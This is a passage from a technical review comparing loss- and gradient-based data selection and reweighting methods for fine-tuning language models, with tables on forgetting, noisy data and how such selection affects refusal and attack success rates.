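where $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\tau$ is the median loss over the dataset. The weights stay fixed throughout training. For losses of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5, $\tau$ is 2, and the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.474, 0.288, 0.174 and 0.064. LinUpper gave the same four samples 0.124, 0.204, 0.336 and 0.336.

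The derivations differ mainly in sign. Sanyal and colleagues choose the weights that minimise the weighted average loss plus a penalty for concentrating on a few samples. Sow and colleagues in effect maximise the weighted average loss gap, with the same kind of penalty and a cap.

The main language experiment fine-tuned two small models on MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The school mathematics test GSM8K measured the new skill. Commonsense questions, MMLU and the programming test MBPP measured what the models retained. The L2 rows show a standard alternative that penalises the squared distance between the new and original parameters. All scores are percentages.

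| Model | Training | GSM8K | Commonsense | MMLU | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 24.5 | 57.2 | 49.6 | 28.4 |
| | Standard | 63.4 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 16.8 |
| | L2 penalty | 62.9 | 57.0 | 48.4 | 24.8 |
| | FLOW | 62.6 | 57.6 | 49.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 26.0 | 54.5 | 54.3 | 38.0 |
| | Standard | 67.0 | 50.7 | 45.3 | 17.8 |
| | L2 penalty | 66.9 | 53.6 | 51.3 | 33.6 |
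| | FLOW | 65.6 | 54.3 | 51.9 | 36.0 |

FLOW scored about 1 point lower on the new task than standard fine-tuning but prevented most of the forgetting. On Llama, standard fine-tuning lowered the programming score from 38.0 to 17.8, while FLOW lowered it only to 36.0.

Part of this difference may come from the learning rate. Sanyal and colleagues chose each method's rate by its GSM8K score, and standard fine-tuning got twice FLOW's rate on both models. A lower rate usually reduces forgetting by itself, and the paper does not report retention for standard fine-tuning at FLOW's rate. The L2 runs did use FLOW's rate, and FLOW's lead over them was much smaller, averaging 0.8 points on Gemma and 0.6 on Llama across the four tests. These figures come from single runs.

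FLOW can also lose more accuracy on the new task. In image classification with a ResNet-50 network, it kept accuracy on the original task at 76.1 percent, compared with 36.9 percent after standard fine-tuning. But average accuracy on the new tasks was 86.3 percent with FLOW and 91.8 percent with standard fine-tuning.

Sanyal and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model, in which the samples with the highest original losses are those on which the old and new solutions disagree most. Giving these samples little weight removes most of the gradient along the direction from the old solution to the new one, so training slows in that direction and the model can stop partway. With well-chosen settings, the model's total error on both tasks is no higher than that of the best average of the old and new parameters.

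The method works when it weights whole responses, but not when it weights single tokens. When Sanyal and colleagues weighted each token by its own loss, Gemma scored 23.7 percent on GSM8K after fine-tuning, slightly below its score before training. Most token weights were close to 0 or 1, and the researchers suspect that the tokens with almost no weight were needed to learn the new skill. An easy response can still contain a few high-loss tokens, and weighting the response by its average loss keeps those tokens in training.

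### Whether the two aims reconcile the rules

The two groups largely agree that a sample with high loss tends to move the model further from its current state. Sow and colleagues start from random parameters, with no abilities to preserve, and want the model to move quickly, while Sanyal and colleagues start from a capable model and want to limit how far it moves. The small drop in GSM8K scores under FLOW fits both accounts, since down-weighting hard samples should slow learning of the new task.

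The rules also use losses from different points in training. LinUpper uses the current model's loss, so a hard sample loses weight once the model has learned it. FLOW uses the original model's loss, so the same sample keeps a low weight for the whole run. The rules differ most clearly on samples that are easy from the start. FLOW gives these a high weight to keep the model close to the original, while LinUpper gives them a low weight as redundant.

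The different aims explain most of the contradiction, but fine-tuning usually has both, so this distinction does not settle which rule a developer should use. The results of Wen and colleagues also do not fit a simple trade-off between the aims. Their weights favour questions the model cannot yet solve, yet they preserved the 1.7-billion-parameter model's performance on GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert science questions. The score was 25.8 percent before training, 17.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 26.3 percent after fine-tuning with the weights.

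Much of the damage may come from problems the model already solves in its own way, where training on an expert's different solution changes the model without adding a skill. The success-based rule drops these samples because the model solves them, and FLOW would give them little weight because their loss is high. LinUpper would keep them, but none of these experiments tests that difference directly.

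The choice of rule affects safety, although neither rule's aim includes it. A chat model that already refuses harmful requests will assign a low loss to many refusals written in its usual style, so LinUpper would reduce their weight and FLOW would increase it. The section "Why scores built for task performance misjudge safety-critical samples" covers the consequences.

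## How the scores behave on noisy and repetitive data

A high loss means that the model gave a response a low probability, but the reason can vary. For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", the correct response, 408, may have a high loss if the model cannot multiply. If the model can multiply, the wrong answer 398 has a high loss, and so does "four hundred and eight" if the model normally writes digits. Training on the first response teaches the model a skill, the second teaches it an error, and the third mostly teaches it a format.

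The gradient norm has the same ambiguity. At the model's output, the gradient's entry for each possible token is that token's predicted probability, minus 1 if it is the token in the response. If the model gave the response token a probability of 0.01, its entry is −0.99, whether the token is right or wrong.

*Utility-Diversity Aware Online Batch Selection for LLM Supervised Fine-tuning* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2025) classifies samples by their loss before and after training. A sample is informative if its loss falls from high to low, too hard if its loss stays high, and too easy if its loss stays low. A trainer choosing a batch knows only the loss before training. Even the loss after training would not always show whether a sample is informative, because a model can memorise a wrong answer it sees several times, and the loss on that sample then also falls from high to low.

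Scoring samples against a target, as RHO-Loss and gradient alignment do, reduces the ambiguity. But alignment can also give high scores for the wrong feature. Chen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kim and colleagues in which gradient similarity reflected the format of an answer more than the meaning of the task.

### A test with swapped responses

Chen and colleagues tested several selectors on training data that was partly wrong, using the same four tasks as in their retest of GREATS. They replaced the responses to a random 20 or 40 percent of the training prompts with responses written for other prompts in the same task. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on clean questions.

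The comparison included the paper's own method, LOOM (Leave-One-Out Matching), which scores each sample against the rest of its batch. It also included UDS (Utility-Diversity Sampling), by Zou and colleagues, and GradMatch, which looks for a subset whose combined gradient reproduces that of the whole batch. Every selector again kept 64 of 128 candidates per step. The last three columns give the average percent accuracy on the four tasks for each share of corrupted training data.

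| Method | Corrupted share of picks, at 20% corruption | Clean data | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 20.0 | 54.20 | 51.10 | 47.35 |
| Random half | 20.0 | 52.55 | 49.60 | 45.70 |
| Highest loss | 43.6 | 52.78 | 47.20 | 41.90 |
| GradMatch | 27.5 | 53.68 | 50.20 | 46.30 |
| UDS | 15.2 | 56.03 | 53.05 | 49.40 |
| GREATS | 9.8 | 54.58 | 52.70 | 50.10 |
| LOOM | 3.6 | 56.53 | 55.40 | 53.30 |

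Highest-loss selection was slightly better than random selection on clean data and clearly worse on corrupted data. However, the figure of 43.6 percent for the share of selected samples that were corrupted is too high for the set-up described. With a fifth of the data corrupted and half of each batch kept, corrupted samples could make up at most 40 percent of the selection. Either this measurement used a smaller selection than the accuracy runs, or the figure is wrong. The drop in accuracy is still consistent with the rule picking most of the corrupted samples.

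GREATS kept about a quarter of the corrupted samples it processed, and LOOM kept less than a tenth. GREATS beat full-batch training by only 0.4 points on clean data, but by 1.6 points at 20 percent corruption and 2.8 at 40 percent. A target therefore seems to help more when the data contain errors. However, GREATS used five clean validation examples per task, and a developer who takes validation examples from the same flawed source as the training data would have less protection.

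UDS beat the full batch by about 2 points at every level of corruption, so most of its advantage came from something other than filtering out errors.

Chen and colleagues ran all the methods they compared themselves, and no other group has reported the same test. They gave all the gradient-based methods the same Adam-scaled gradients, which makes the comparison fairer but means their version of GREATS differs from the published one. They did not test RHO-Loss or gradient-norm selection, so the evidence that large gradients indicate errors still comes mainly from Pruthi and colleagues' work on mislabelled images.

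The corruption was also easier to detect than many real errors. A response to a different prompt usually has no connection with the question, whereas many real errors are a single wrong step in an otherwise sensible answer. On the multiple-choice tasks, a swapped one-letter response may be correct by chance.

The accuracy scores may partly measure format. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 38.3 percent on MMLU after full-batch training on clean data, with no solved examples in the prompt. In another experiment in the same paper, it scored 64.1 percent after training on mixed instruction data, with five solved questions in each prompt.

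### Leaving a sample out of its own target

LOOM filters errors without clean validation data because randomly corrupted samples rarely agree with one another. Suppose a batch contains three clean samples and a corrupted one. The table gives each sample's average inner product with the batch, first including the sample itself and then excluding it.

| Sample | Gradient | Score with itself | Score without itself |
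|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | (2, 1) | 4.5 | 4.33 |
| Clean 2 | (2, −1) | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| Clean 3 | (2, 0) | 3 | 2.67 |
| Corrupted | (0, 6) | 9 | 0 |

The corrupted sample ranks first when the target includes its own gradient. That gradient's inner product with itself is 36, and a quarter of this, 9, is the sample's entire score. When the target excludes that gradient, the sample ranks last because its gradient's inner products with the others sum to zero.

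GradMatch includes each sample in its own target, which may explain why it picked corrupted samples more often than chance. When Chen and colleagues put each sample back into LOOM's target and changed nothing else, average accuracy on clean data fell from 56.53 to 53.74 percent, below that of the full batch.

LOOM also weights the samples it selects. Its derivation models each sample's gradient as a signal, shared with the rest of the training data, plus noise specific to that sample. Weighting each sample by its signal divided by the mean squared length of its noise gives the most accurate estimate of the shared gradient. If two samples have the same signal but one's noise is three times as long, the cleaner sample should get nine times the weight. LOOM approximates these weights from the inner products within the batch, so it does not require the signal or the noise to be known in advance.

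This model also explains how half a batch can give a better update than the unweighted full batch, which happens only if the samples differ enough in noise. Suppose four samples carry the same signal, with noise of mean squared length 0.25, 0.25, 1 and 1. The average of all four gradients has an expected squared error of $2.5/16 = 0.156$, and the average of the two cleaner ones has an error of $0.5/4 = 0.125$. If the cleaner two had noise of mean squared length 0.5 each, the errors would be 0.188 for all four and 0.25 for the two, so the full batch would be better.

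Chen and colleagues estimated these differences for seven models and four tasks. Most batches were well above the threshold at which half a batch works better than the full batch, but batches of science questions, which are short and uniform, were close to it. LOOM's gains were larger where the estimated differences were larger (rank correlation 0.86).

When Chen and colleagues sorted candidates into ten groups by loss, LOOM's average weight increased up to the seventh group and dropped sharply only in the highest-loss group, so LOOM does not simply give more weight to easy samples. This pattern falls between the LinUpper and Quadratic rules of Sow and colleagues.

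The method discards some useful samples. Chen and colleagues inspected the 500 samples with the lowest weights in one MMLU run. They judged 31 percent to have answers inconsistent with the question and 19 percent to be truncated or malformed. Another 17 percent contained an explanation but no answer letter, and 14 percent were near-copies of other samples in the batch. The remaining 19 percent were correct and well formed, but their gradients conflicted with those of the rest of the batch.

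An error that many samples share would be harder to detect. If a faulty script put the same wrong unit into a fifth of the responses, the gradients of those samples would reinforce one another. The corruption test used random replacements, so it does not cover this case.

### Near-copies and rare samples

A near-copy creates the same problem on a small scale. If the toy batch contained a second copy of the corrupted sample, each copy would be part of the other's target, so each would score 9, the highest in the batch, instead of 0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing duplicates first, or leaving a sample's whole group of near-copies out of its target.

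UDS handles repetition by comparing new candidates with samples it has already used. It works from the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities. For each sample, these form a matrix $L(z)$ with one row per position in the text and one column per token in the vocabulary. Random projection compresses this matrix into a short vector $e(z)$, and a buffer $Q$ stores the vectors of recently selected samples. The score is

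$$s(z) = \lVert L(z) \rVert_* + \frac{\alpha}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \lVert e(z) - e(q) \rVert$$

The first term is the nuclear norm, and the second is the average distance from the buffer, weighted by $\alpha$. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which grows when the logits are larger and when the rows differ more from one another. A matrix with rows (3, 0) and (3, 0) has a nuclear norm of about 4.2, while one with rows (3, 0) and (0, 3) has a nuclear norm of 6, although both contain the same numbers. The first term is therefore higher for samples on which the model predicts varied tokens than for samples on which it repeats itself. Zou and colleagues also found that, within batches of MMLU training data, the nuclear norm correlated strongly with how much a sample's own loss fell in training.

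The nuclear norm does not measure how well the model's predictions match the response, so it cannot directly detect a wrong answer. This is consistent with the modest filtering by UDS in the corruption test.

The buffer also protects against only some kinds of repetition. UDS updates it after choosing a batch, so two copies in the same batch get the same score, and UDS may select both. Because the score uses the average distance, a copy of one buffered sample can still score highly if it is far from the others. GREATS, by contrast, penalises overlap within a batch but keeps no record of earlier batches, although its repeated scoring may detect samples the model has already learned.

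Methods that score samples by agreement can also underweight rare data. When Chen and colleagues pooled their four training sets, school mathematics made up only 5.3 percent of the samples. LOOM scored 54.3 percent on the mathematics test, below the 55.1 percent of full-batch training, because most of each target came from other tasks. Computing a separate target for each source raised the score to 57.9 percent, but this requires the developer to know each sample's source.

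Validation examples can supply information that the training data lack. In an experiment with a mixed, mostly English instruction pool, GREATS, which uses validation examples, scored 60.4 percent on the multilingual test TyDiQA, while LOOM scored 58.9 percent. LOOM did better on MMLU and on reasoning tasks, and the two methods' averages were within 0.2 points of each other. Combining the two methods' targets gave the best average.

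### Gains that may not last

GREATS estimates the validation loss after one step, and most other online scores are also limited to the current batch. Two updates can lower the current loss by the same amount but move the model differently in directions that matter only for later tasks. *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Zeng and Yang, 2026) calls selection that ignores this difference myopic.

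The experiments fine-tune a model in stages on general instructions, mathematics, code, reasoning and safety. Each selector keeps 25 percent of the data. The results include the score on the current stage and the area under the early learning curve of the next stage, which is higher if the model learns faster. Forgetting is the average drop from the best score on each earlier stage. Another score measures performance on data that differ from the training data.

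| Selector | Current stage | Early learning of next stage | Forgetting | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 | 54.0 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 | 48.1 |
| Gradient-based | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 | 46.5 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 55.7 |
| Utility and diversity | 62.0 | 0.62 | 5.5 | 55.0 |

In these figures, loss-based and gradient-based selection beat random selection by about 4 points on the current stage, but the model then learns the next stage more slowly and forgets almost twice as much. Selecting for diversity avoids most of the slowdown and forgetting. A method modelled on UDS keeps most of the early gain with only a little more forgetting than random selection.

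It is unclear whether these numbers come from real fine-tuning runs. The paper describes its model only as an "8B-class open LLM", lists candidate datasets instead of naming the ones used, and refers to an "intended implementation". The table is therefore better read as an illustration of the hypothesis than as evidence for it. The result would not apply directly to GREATS in any case, because the gradient-based selector in the paper ranks samples mainly by gradient norm.

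It is plausible that repeated updates in a narrow set of directions could overwrite abilities that the current task does not use. Yang and colleagues measured how far the selected gradients concentrate in one direction, and reported 0.63 for gradient-based selection and 0.31 for random selection. Sanyal and colleagues provide stronger evidence for part of this mechanism, because giving less weight to high-loss samples reduced forgetting in models they trained. But they tested weighting by the original model's loss, not online selection.

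### Rankings in a shared codebase

Differences between methods often reflect differences in code, data and tuning. To reduce these differences, Liang and colleagues used DataFlex to fine-tune two models on a 100,000-sample instruction dataset and tested them on MMLU. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| LESS, updated during training | 45.2 | 45.0 |
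| Loss-based reweighting | 42.9 | 45.3 |
| TSDS | 42.9 | 34.5 |
| Loss-based selection | 40.0 | 42.9 |
| Random selection | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| All data | 39.4 | 31.9 |

LESS uses gradient alignment. TSDS chooses data before training by comparing text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) with those of target examples. Both methods had access to MMLU validation questions as a target. The loss-based reweighting method of Sow and colleagues matched LESS on the smaller model without a target.

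In Liang and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, reweighting beat training on all the data by 13.4 points, and random selection, which ignores the model, beat it by 11.2. They emphasise the 13.4-point gain as evidence for adapting to the current model, but the scores account for only about 2 points of it. The rest must come from some other difference in how the runs were set up. On Mistral-7B, where random selection and full-data training were almost equal, LESS was about 6 points ahead of both.

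The rankings also changed between benchmarks. On Mistral-7B, an embedding-based method called NEAR scored 27.3 percent on school mathematics, where no other method exceeded 12.8 percent, but it had the lowest score on a set of easy science questions. With Qwen3-14B, reweighting and TSDS were almost equal on MMLU, but TSDS led by 4.8 points on a harder mathematics test.

Selecting samples by loss alone scored within 1 point of random selection on both DataFlex models, as it did in Chen and colleagues' retest on clean data. How well GREATS performs is less certain because DataFlex did not include it. DataFlex also omitted LOOM and UDS. The strong results of LESS support the broader approach of selecting samples whose gradients align with a target's, at least when the target resembles the test.

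### Reweighting and selection at equal compute

The amount of computation that selection saves over reweighting depends on the score. If a forward pass on the whole batch takes 1 unit of computation and a backward pass takes 2, full-batch training takes 3 units, with or without weights. A selector that scores all candidates with a forward pass, then runs a forward and a backward pass on half of them, takes about 2.5 units, so it should run about 1.2 times as fast. Chen and colleagues measured a similar speed for UDS, 1.21 times that of full-batch training. LOOM and GREATS ran at 0.95 and 0.92 times the full-batch speed because both compute gradients for all the candidates.

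Speed per step matters less than the time needed to reach a given accuracy. UDS reached the final accuracy of full-batch training in 51 percent of the time, LOOM in 60 percent and GREATS in 96 percent. These figures compare a selector partway through its run with a complete full-batch run. The study did not report the accuracy of a full-batch run planned for half the time, with a shorter learning-rate schedule. It also gave random selection no extra steps, although random selection ran 1.74 times as fast as full-batch training.

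LOOM allows a direct comparison of selection and reweighting because it computes the same gradients for both. Reweighting all 128 samples gave an average accuracy of 56.61 percent, and selecting 64 samples and weighting them gave 56.53 percent. Giving the 64 selected samples equal weights lowered the average to 55.81 percent. So the weights helped, but dropping samples did not improve accuracy further.

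In DataFlex, the reweighting method scored 0.3 points higher than LESS on one model and 2.3 points lower on the other. Total computation was not equal across these runs. Reweighting needed less extra computation because it used losses that training had already computed, while LESS had to collect and compress gradients.

*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* (2026) makes the strongest claim for reweighting. It introduces ADAPT, which keeps every sample and adjusts each one's learning rate during training. The paper reports that ADAPT consistently outperformed offline selection and earlier online methods, in both pretraining and instruction tuning, with the same total number of arithmetic operations. According to Liang and colleagues, however, ADAPT weights samples by how similar their embeddings are to those of validation examples, not by loss or gradients. Its results therefore support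 keeping all the data, but do not show that weighting by loss would do better than selecting by gradient with the same amount of computation.

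## Why scores built for task performance misjudge safety-critical samples

GREATS, RHO-Loss and LinUpper all aim to make a model learn a task faster or better, and none of their formulas includes a term for refusal. Selecting fine-tuning data with them can make a model less safe in three ways. Samples that help the task but weaken refusal may rank at the top. Refusals that the model already gives may be discarded, although training on them may preserve that behaviour. Selecting for large gradients may also favour the samples that weaken refusal fastest. The first risk follows directly from how the scores work, but the evidence on discarded refusals is indirect and the evidence on large gradients is mixed.

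### Two targets, two rankings

Suppose a model has two parameters. The gradient of the task's validation loss is $(2, 1)$, and the gradient of the loss on a set of refusals is $(-1, 2)$. A sample's task score is the inner product of its gradient with the first of these, and its refusal score is the inner product with the second. A positive score means that a small gradient descent step on the sample lowers the corresponding loss.

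| Sample | Gradient | Gradient norm | Task score | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, −1) | 3.16 | 5 | −5 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3 | 1 |
| R | (1, 3) | 3.16 | 5 | 5 |

The task ranking puts P ahead of Q. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on P lowers the task loss by about 0.05 and raises the refusal loss by the same amount. A step on Q lowers the task loss less, but it also slightly lowers the refusal loss.

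P ranks above Q partly because its gradient has a larger norm. Ranking by cosine would put Q first, at 0.95 against 0.71. But normalising does not distinguish P from R, which have the same norm, task score and cosine yet opposite effects on refusal. No score computed from only the task gradient and the gradient norm can separate them.

The same holds for methods that rank text by quality. *T-SHIRT* (2025), a method for choosing instruction data, lists among its limitations that it selects only for quality and does not address security.

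In this example the two target gradients are at right angles, so the task score doesn't indicate whether a sample strengthens or weakens refusal. Chance would produce roughly the same result in a real model, because random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) starts from a null model in which task updates affect the safety-relevant directions only by accident, so refusal should decline slowly and smoothly. The paper argues that experiments contradict this, citing work in which refusal dropped sharply within five gradient steps on ordinary instruction data.

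### The overlap of useful and harmful directions

If the overlap is not accidental, a high task score could itself be a warning sign. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, measured the overlap directly. They paired harmful requests with safe responses in one dataset and with harmful responses in another, and defined a contrastive loss:

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) = L(\theta; D_{\text{safe}}) - L(\theta; D_{\text{harmful}})$$

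The loss $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model assigns much higher probability to safe responses than to harmful ones, so moving along $+\nabla L_{\text{safe}}$ makes the model more harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the model along $-\nabla L_{\text{useful}}$ to lower the task loss. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca and found that the cosine between these two directions was above 0.3 in many layers and at many points in training. The loss on harmful responses fell along with the task loss, although the training data contained no such responses.

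That fall alone would be weak evidence, because a model that learns the general style of Alpaca answers may find any answer in that style easier to predict. The contrastive loss partly controls for this by subtracting the loss on one kind of response from the loss on the other. But Alpaca answers and harmful answers both comply with the request, while refusals do not, so some of the overlap may reflect training on compliance.

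A cosine of 0.3 is large compared with chance, but it means that only 9 percent of the task update's squared length lies along the harmful direction. In the two-parameter example, changing the refusal gradient to $(-2, 2)$ gives it a cosine of −0.32 with the task gradient, which is about the overlap that Wu and colleagues found. The refusal scores of P, Q and R become −8, 0 and 4. A sample whose gradient equals the task gradient has the highest possible cosine score, but its refusal score is now −2. R still helps with both the task and refusal, so a trainer who could measure the refusal score would not have to give up the task.

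Wu and colleagues also tracked how much a small parameter step in the harmful direction would change the task loss. During ordinary fine-tuning, the running total of these changes fell well below zero, meaning that harmful steps would have lowered the task loss. To first order, each change is the step size times the inner product of $\nabla L_{\text{useful}}$ and $\nabla L_{\text{safe}}$, so this measurement confirms the cosine result but adds little independent evidence.

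The effect on behaviour was less uniform. Wu and colleagues gave the models 1,000 harmful prompts and measured the share of responses that a moderation model flagged as unsafe. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the average share across three models from 32.5 to 37.4 percent. When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and seven other tasks, the share rose on five of the eight and fell on three. One of those three, a medical chat dataset, lowered it from 30.9 to 27.3 percent. They measured gradient overlap only on Alpaca, so it is unclear whether the tasks that lowered the share also had less overlap.

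Safety-Aware Probing (SAP) uses 50 safe and 50 harmful responses to find the harmful direction at every step. It then slightly perturbs the model's hidden states (internal activations) so that harmful updates no longer lower the task loss. After Alpaca fine-tuning with SAP, an average of 23.1 percent of responses were unsafe, a lower share than before fine-tuning. Task responses were about as good as with ordinary training, but each step took around 2.5 times as long. The result suggests that the harmful direction can be separated from the one that lowers the task loss, but only with data that represent refusal.

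### Refusals the model already gives

Adding refusals to the training data is the obvious way to supply that information, but filtering the mixture with a task-oriented score may then remove them.

If a safety-trained chat model gives each token of a refusal a probability of 0.98, the loss is about 0.02 per token and the gradient with respect to that token's logit is −0.02. For a task response whose tokens have a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 and the gradient is −0.9, 45 times as large. Highest-loss and highest-gradient selection would drop the refusal, and LinUpper would give it little weight. RHO-Loss would score it near zero if the reference model also predicts the refusal well. GREATS multiplies the sample's gradient by a target, so a small gradient would give a small score even if its direction were right. FLOW would instead favour the refusal.

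A sample can be useful despite having almost no gradient, because the gradient only describes the model's current state. Let $r$ be the distance that training has pushed the model away from its best parameters for refusal, with a refusal loss of $\tfrac12 r^2$ and a starting value of $r = 0$. Suppose that each task step increases $r$ by 0.1. After 20 steps $r$ is 2 and the refusal loss is 2. If every step also trains on a refusal, with a learning rate of 0.2, the update is

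$$r_{t+1} = r_t - 0.2\, r_t + 0.1$$

and $r$ levels off at 0.5. The refusal loss after 20 steps is then about 0.12. The refusal had a gradient of exactly zero at the start, so a ranking made before training would have placed it last, yet it prevented most of the damage.

An online score would do somewhat better than an offline one, because the loss on a refusal sample rises as the model drifts, which raises the sample's score. But the trainer would start selecting the sample only after refusal had begun to weaken, and it would still rank below task samples with higher losses.

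This argument is inferred from the formulas, but measurements by Guo and colleagues support its premise about gradients. For 100 refusals, they measured the average squared gradient in each layer along the direction where it was largest. Safety training reduced this maximum by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers, so gradients along the strongest direction were about a tenth as long. The refusals came from the safety training set, so gradients on unfamiliar refusals may shrink less. After fine-tuning on 100 benign samples, the maximum increased 11.2-fold for one weight matrix in the final layer but kept falling in the middle layers. This is consistent with refusals regaining a strong gradient, at least near the output, once the model has started to drift.

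Guo and colleagues also found that training on a few refusals can repair a model's safety after fine-tuning. Ten refusals reduced the attack success rate to zero after fine-tuning on 100 benign samples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. But the model had already stopped refusing reliably when it was trained on these examples, so they presumably had high losses. The experiment does not show whether training on them earlier, when their losses were low, would have prevented the damage.

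The mixing experiments have a similar limitation. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, adding safety examples to Alpaca lowered the share of unsafe responses from 37.4 percent with plain fine-tuning to 26.2 percent. But the original models gave unsafe responses to about a third of the prompts, so the added refusals probably taught them something new as well as preserving the safe behavior they already had.

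Other results suggest that many refusals are redundant. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), 700 examples selected from a safety dataset of 40,000 made reasoning models about as safe as the full set did. The goal was to add safety, though, and a model that needs to learn refusal may benefit from different samples than one that needs to retain it. *DataRx* cites earlier work in which refusals of harmful instructions gave the strongest safety signal of four types of safety data, but its own selection rule favors those that improve on the model's current response. In Luo and colleagues' deletion test, removing the samples that supposedly did the most to help refusal barely changed the safety score, which also gives little support to the idea that a few such samples preserve refusal. However, the test chose samples by influence, not by low loss.

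None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mix refusals into a benign dataset, remove the lowest-loss refusals in one run and an equal number of random refusals in another, and compare the attack success rates.

### High-gradient samples and attack success rate

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of large gradients directly in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They computed the gradient norm of each sample in Dolly, a set of 15,000 benign instructions and answers, under the original Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct models. Using the same settings and three epochs per run, they fine-tuned each model separately on three selections of 3,000 samples: those with the largest norms, those closest to the median norm, and a random set. They then sent the fine-tuned models the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench, a standard safety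 test, and used a safety classifier to count unsafe responses.

| Training data | Qwen-2.5-7B, ASR | Ratio to original | LLaMA-3.1-8B, ASR | Ratio to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 1.0 | 3.2% | 1.0 |
| High-gradient | 18.4% | 8.8 | 15.1% | 4.7 |
| Random | 12.7% | 6.0 | 9.8% | 3.1 |
| Moderate-gradient | 5.8% | 2.8 | 4.9% | 1.5 |

The order is the same for both models. On LLaMA, moderate-gradient samples raised the attack success rate only 1.5 to 2 times, as the paper's text states. On Qwen, contrary to the text, they nearly tripled it, but the increase was still less than a quarter of that caused by high-gradient samples.

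Bach and colleagues also perturbed the parameters of each fine-tuned model in 100 random directions and measured the average safety margin that remained. On Qwen, this margin was 78.5 before training, 48.8 after training on high-gradient samples and 65.5 after training on moderate-gradient ones. The damage therefore appeared in how robustly the model refused as well as in its responses.

Samples with small gradients were safer still, at some cost to the task. This comparison comes from a longer experiment with four tasks:

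| Model | ASR, low-gradient | ASR, moderate-gradient | Task average, low-gradient | Task average, moderate-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.4% | 10.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | 6.0% | 56.3% | 58.1% |

Training on samples with small gradients instead of moderate ones lowered task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points and attack success rate by 1.8 to 5 points. Bach and colleagues recommend moderate gradients by default and small ones where safety is critical. They base their conclusion that damage rises steadily with the gradient norm on two experiments combined, because the three-way comparison on Dolly had no low-gradient group and the longer experiment had no high-gradient group.

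Selecting the samples with the highest loss would probably favour the same damaging samples. In an audit of 10,000 Dolly samples, the average loss per token was 5.23 in the high-gradient group, 2.33 in the moderate group and 1.67 in the low group.

### Fine-tuning on four tasks in sequence

The longer experiment resembles the way a company keeps adapting a deployed model. Bach and colleagues trained each model with LoRA on Dolly, then on school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension, with one epoch per task. Their online selector first removes samples from each batch whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the mean, which leaves about 68 percent. It then computes gradient norms for the rest and selects the samples with norms closest to the median for training, up to 20 percent of the batch.

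The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, averaged over the checkpoints after the four tasks and over three random seeds, with the standard deviation. O-LoRA is an existing method that restricts each new task to parameter directions the earlier tasks did not use.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 36.7 ± 13.6 | 44.2 ± 22.5 | 16.6 ± 7.7 |
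| Random selection | 31.1 ± 14.3 | 31.9 ± 23.3 | 11.8 ± 5.8 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 ± 19.7 | 23.3 ± 28.0 | 6.8 ± 6.5 |
| Moderate-gradient | 10.2 ± 7.1 | 18.3 ± 17.3 | 6.0 ± 5.4 |

Moderate-gradient selection reduced the attack success rate 3.6-fold on Qwen-2.5, 2.4-fold on LLaMA and 2.8-fold on Qwen3 compared with training on all the data. Random selection is the fairer comparison because it shows how much of the benefit comes from training on less data. Compared with random selection, the reductions were 3.0-fold, 1.7-fold and 2.0-fold. Refusal still weakened considerably, with the attack success rate rising to almost five times its original level on Qwen-2.5 and nearly six times on LLaMA.

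The selection did not harm task performance much. Average accuracy on Qwen-2.5 was 60.9 percent, against 59.1 with all samples and 58.9 with random selection. On Qwen3 it was 58.1 percent, against 54.2 with all samples and 55.0 with random selection, mostly because the model lost less of its mathematical ability. On LLaMA the three averages were within half a point of each other.

The standard deviations are large enough to matter, especially on LLaMA. Bach and colleagues attribute them to differences between the four training stages rather than instability within a stage. If so, the method might still beat random selection at every stage, but readers cannot check this because the paper does not report attack success rates for each stage.

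Task order also matters. LLaMA trained on moderate-gradient samples had an attack success rate of 18.3 percent in the original order, but 1.0 and 0.8 percent in two other orders, where random selection gave 7.8 and 15.5 percent. Unless the paper averaged these results differently, changing the order affected safety as much as changing the selection rule did.

Much of the selector's benefit on Qwen3 may come from its loss filter, which excludes samples with unusually high or low losses and requires only a forward pass. In another experiment on that model, keeping 60 percent of each batch instead of 20 raised the attack success rate only from 6.0 to 6.6 percent. At the 60 percent setting, the loss filter removes about 32 percent of the batch, and the gradient criterion removes only another 8 percent. Bach and colleagues do not report a run with the loss filter alone.

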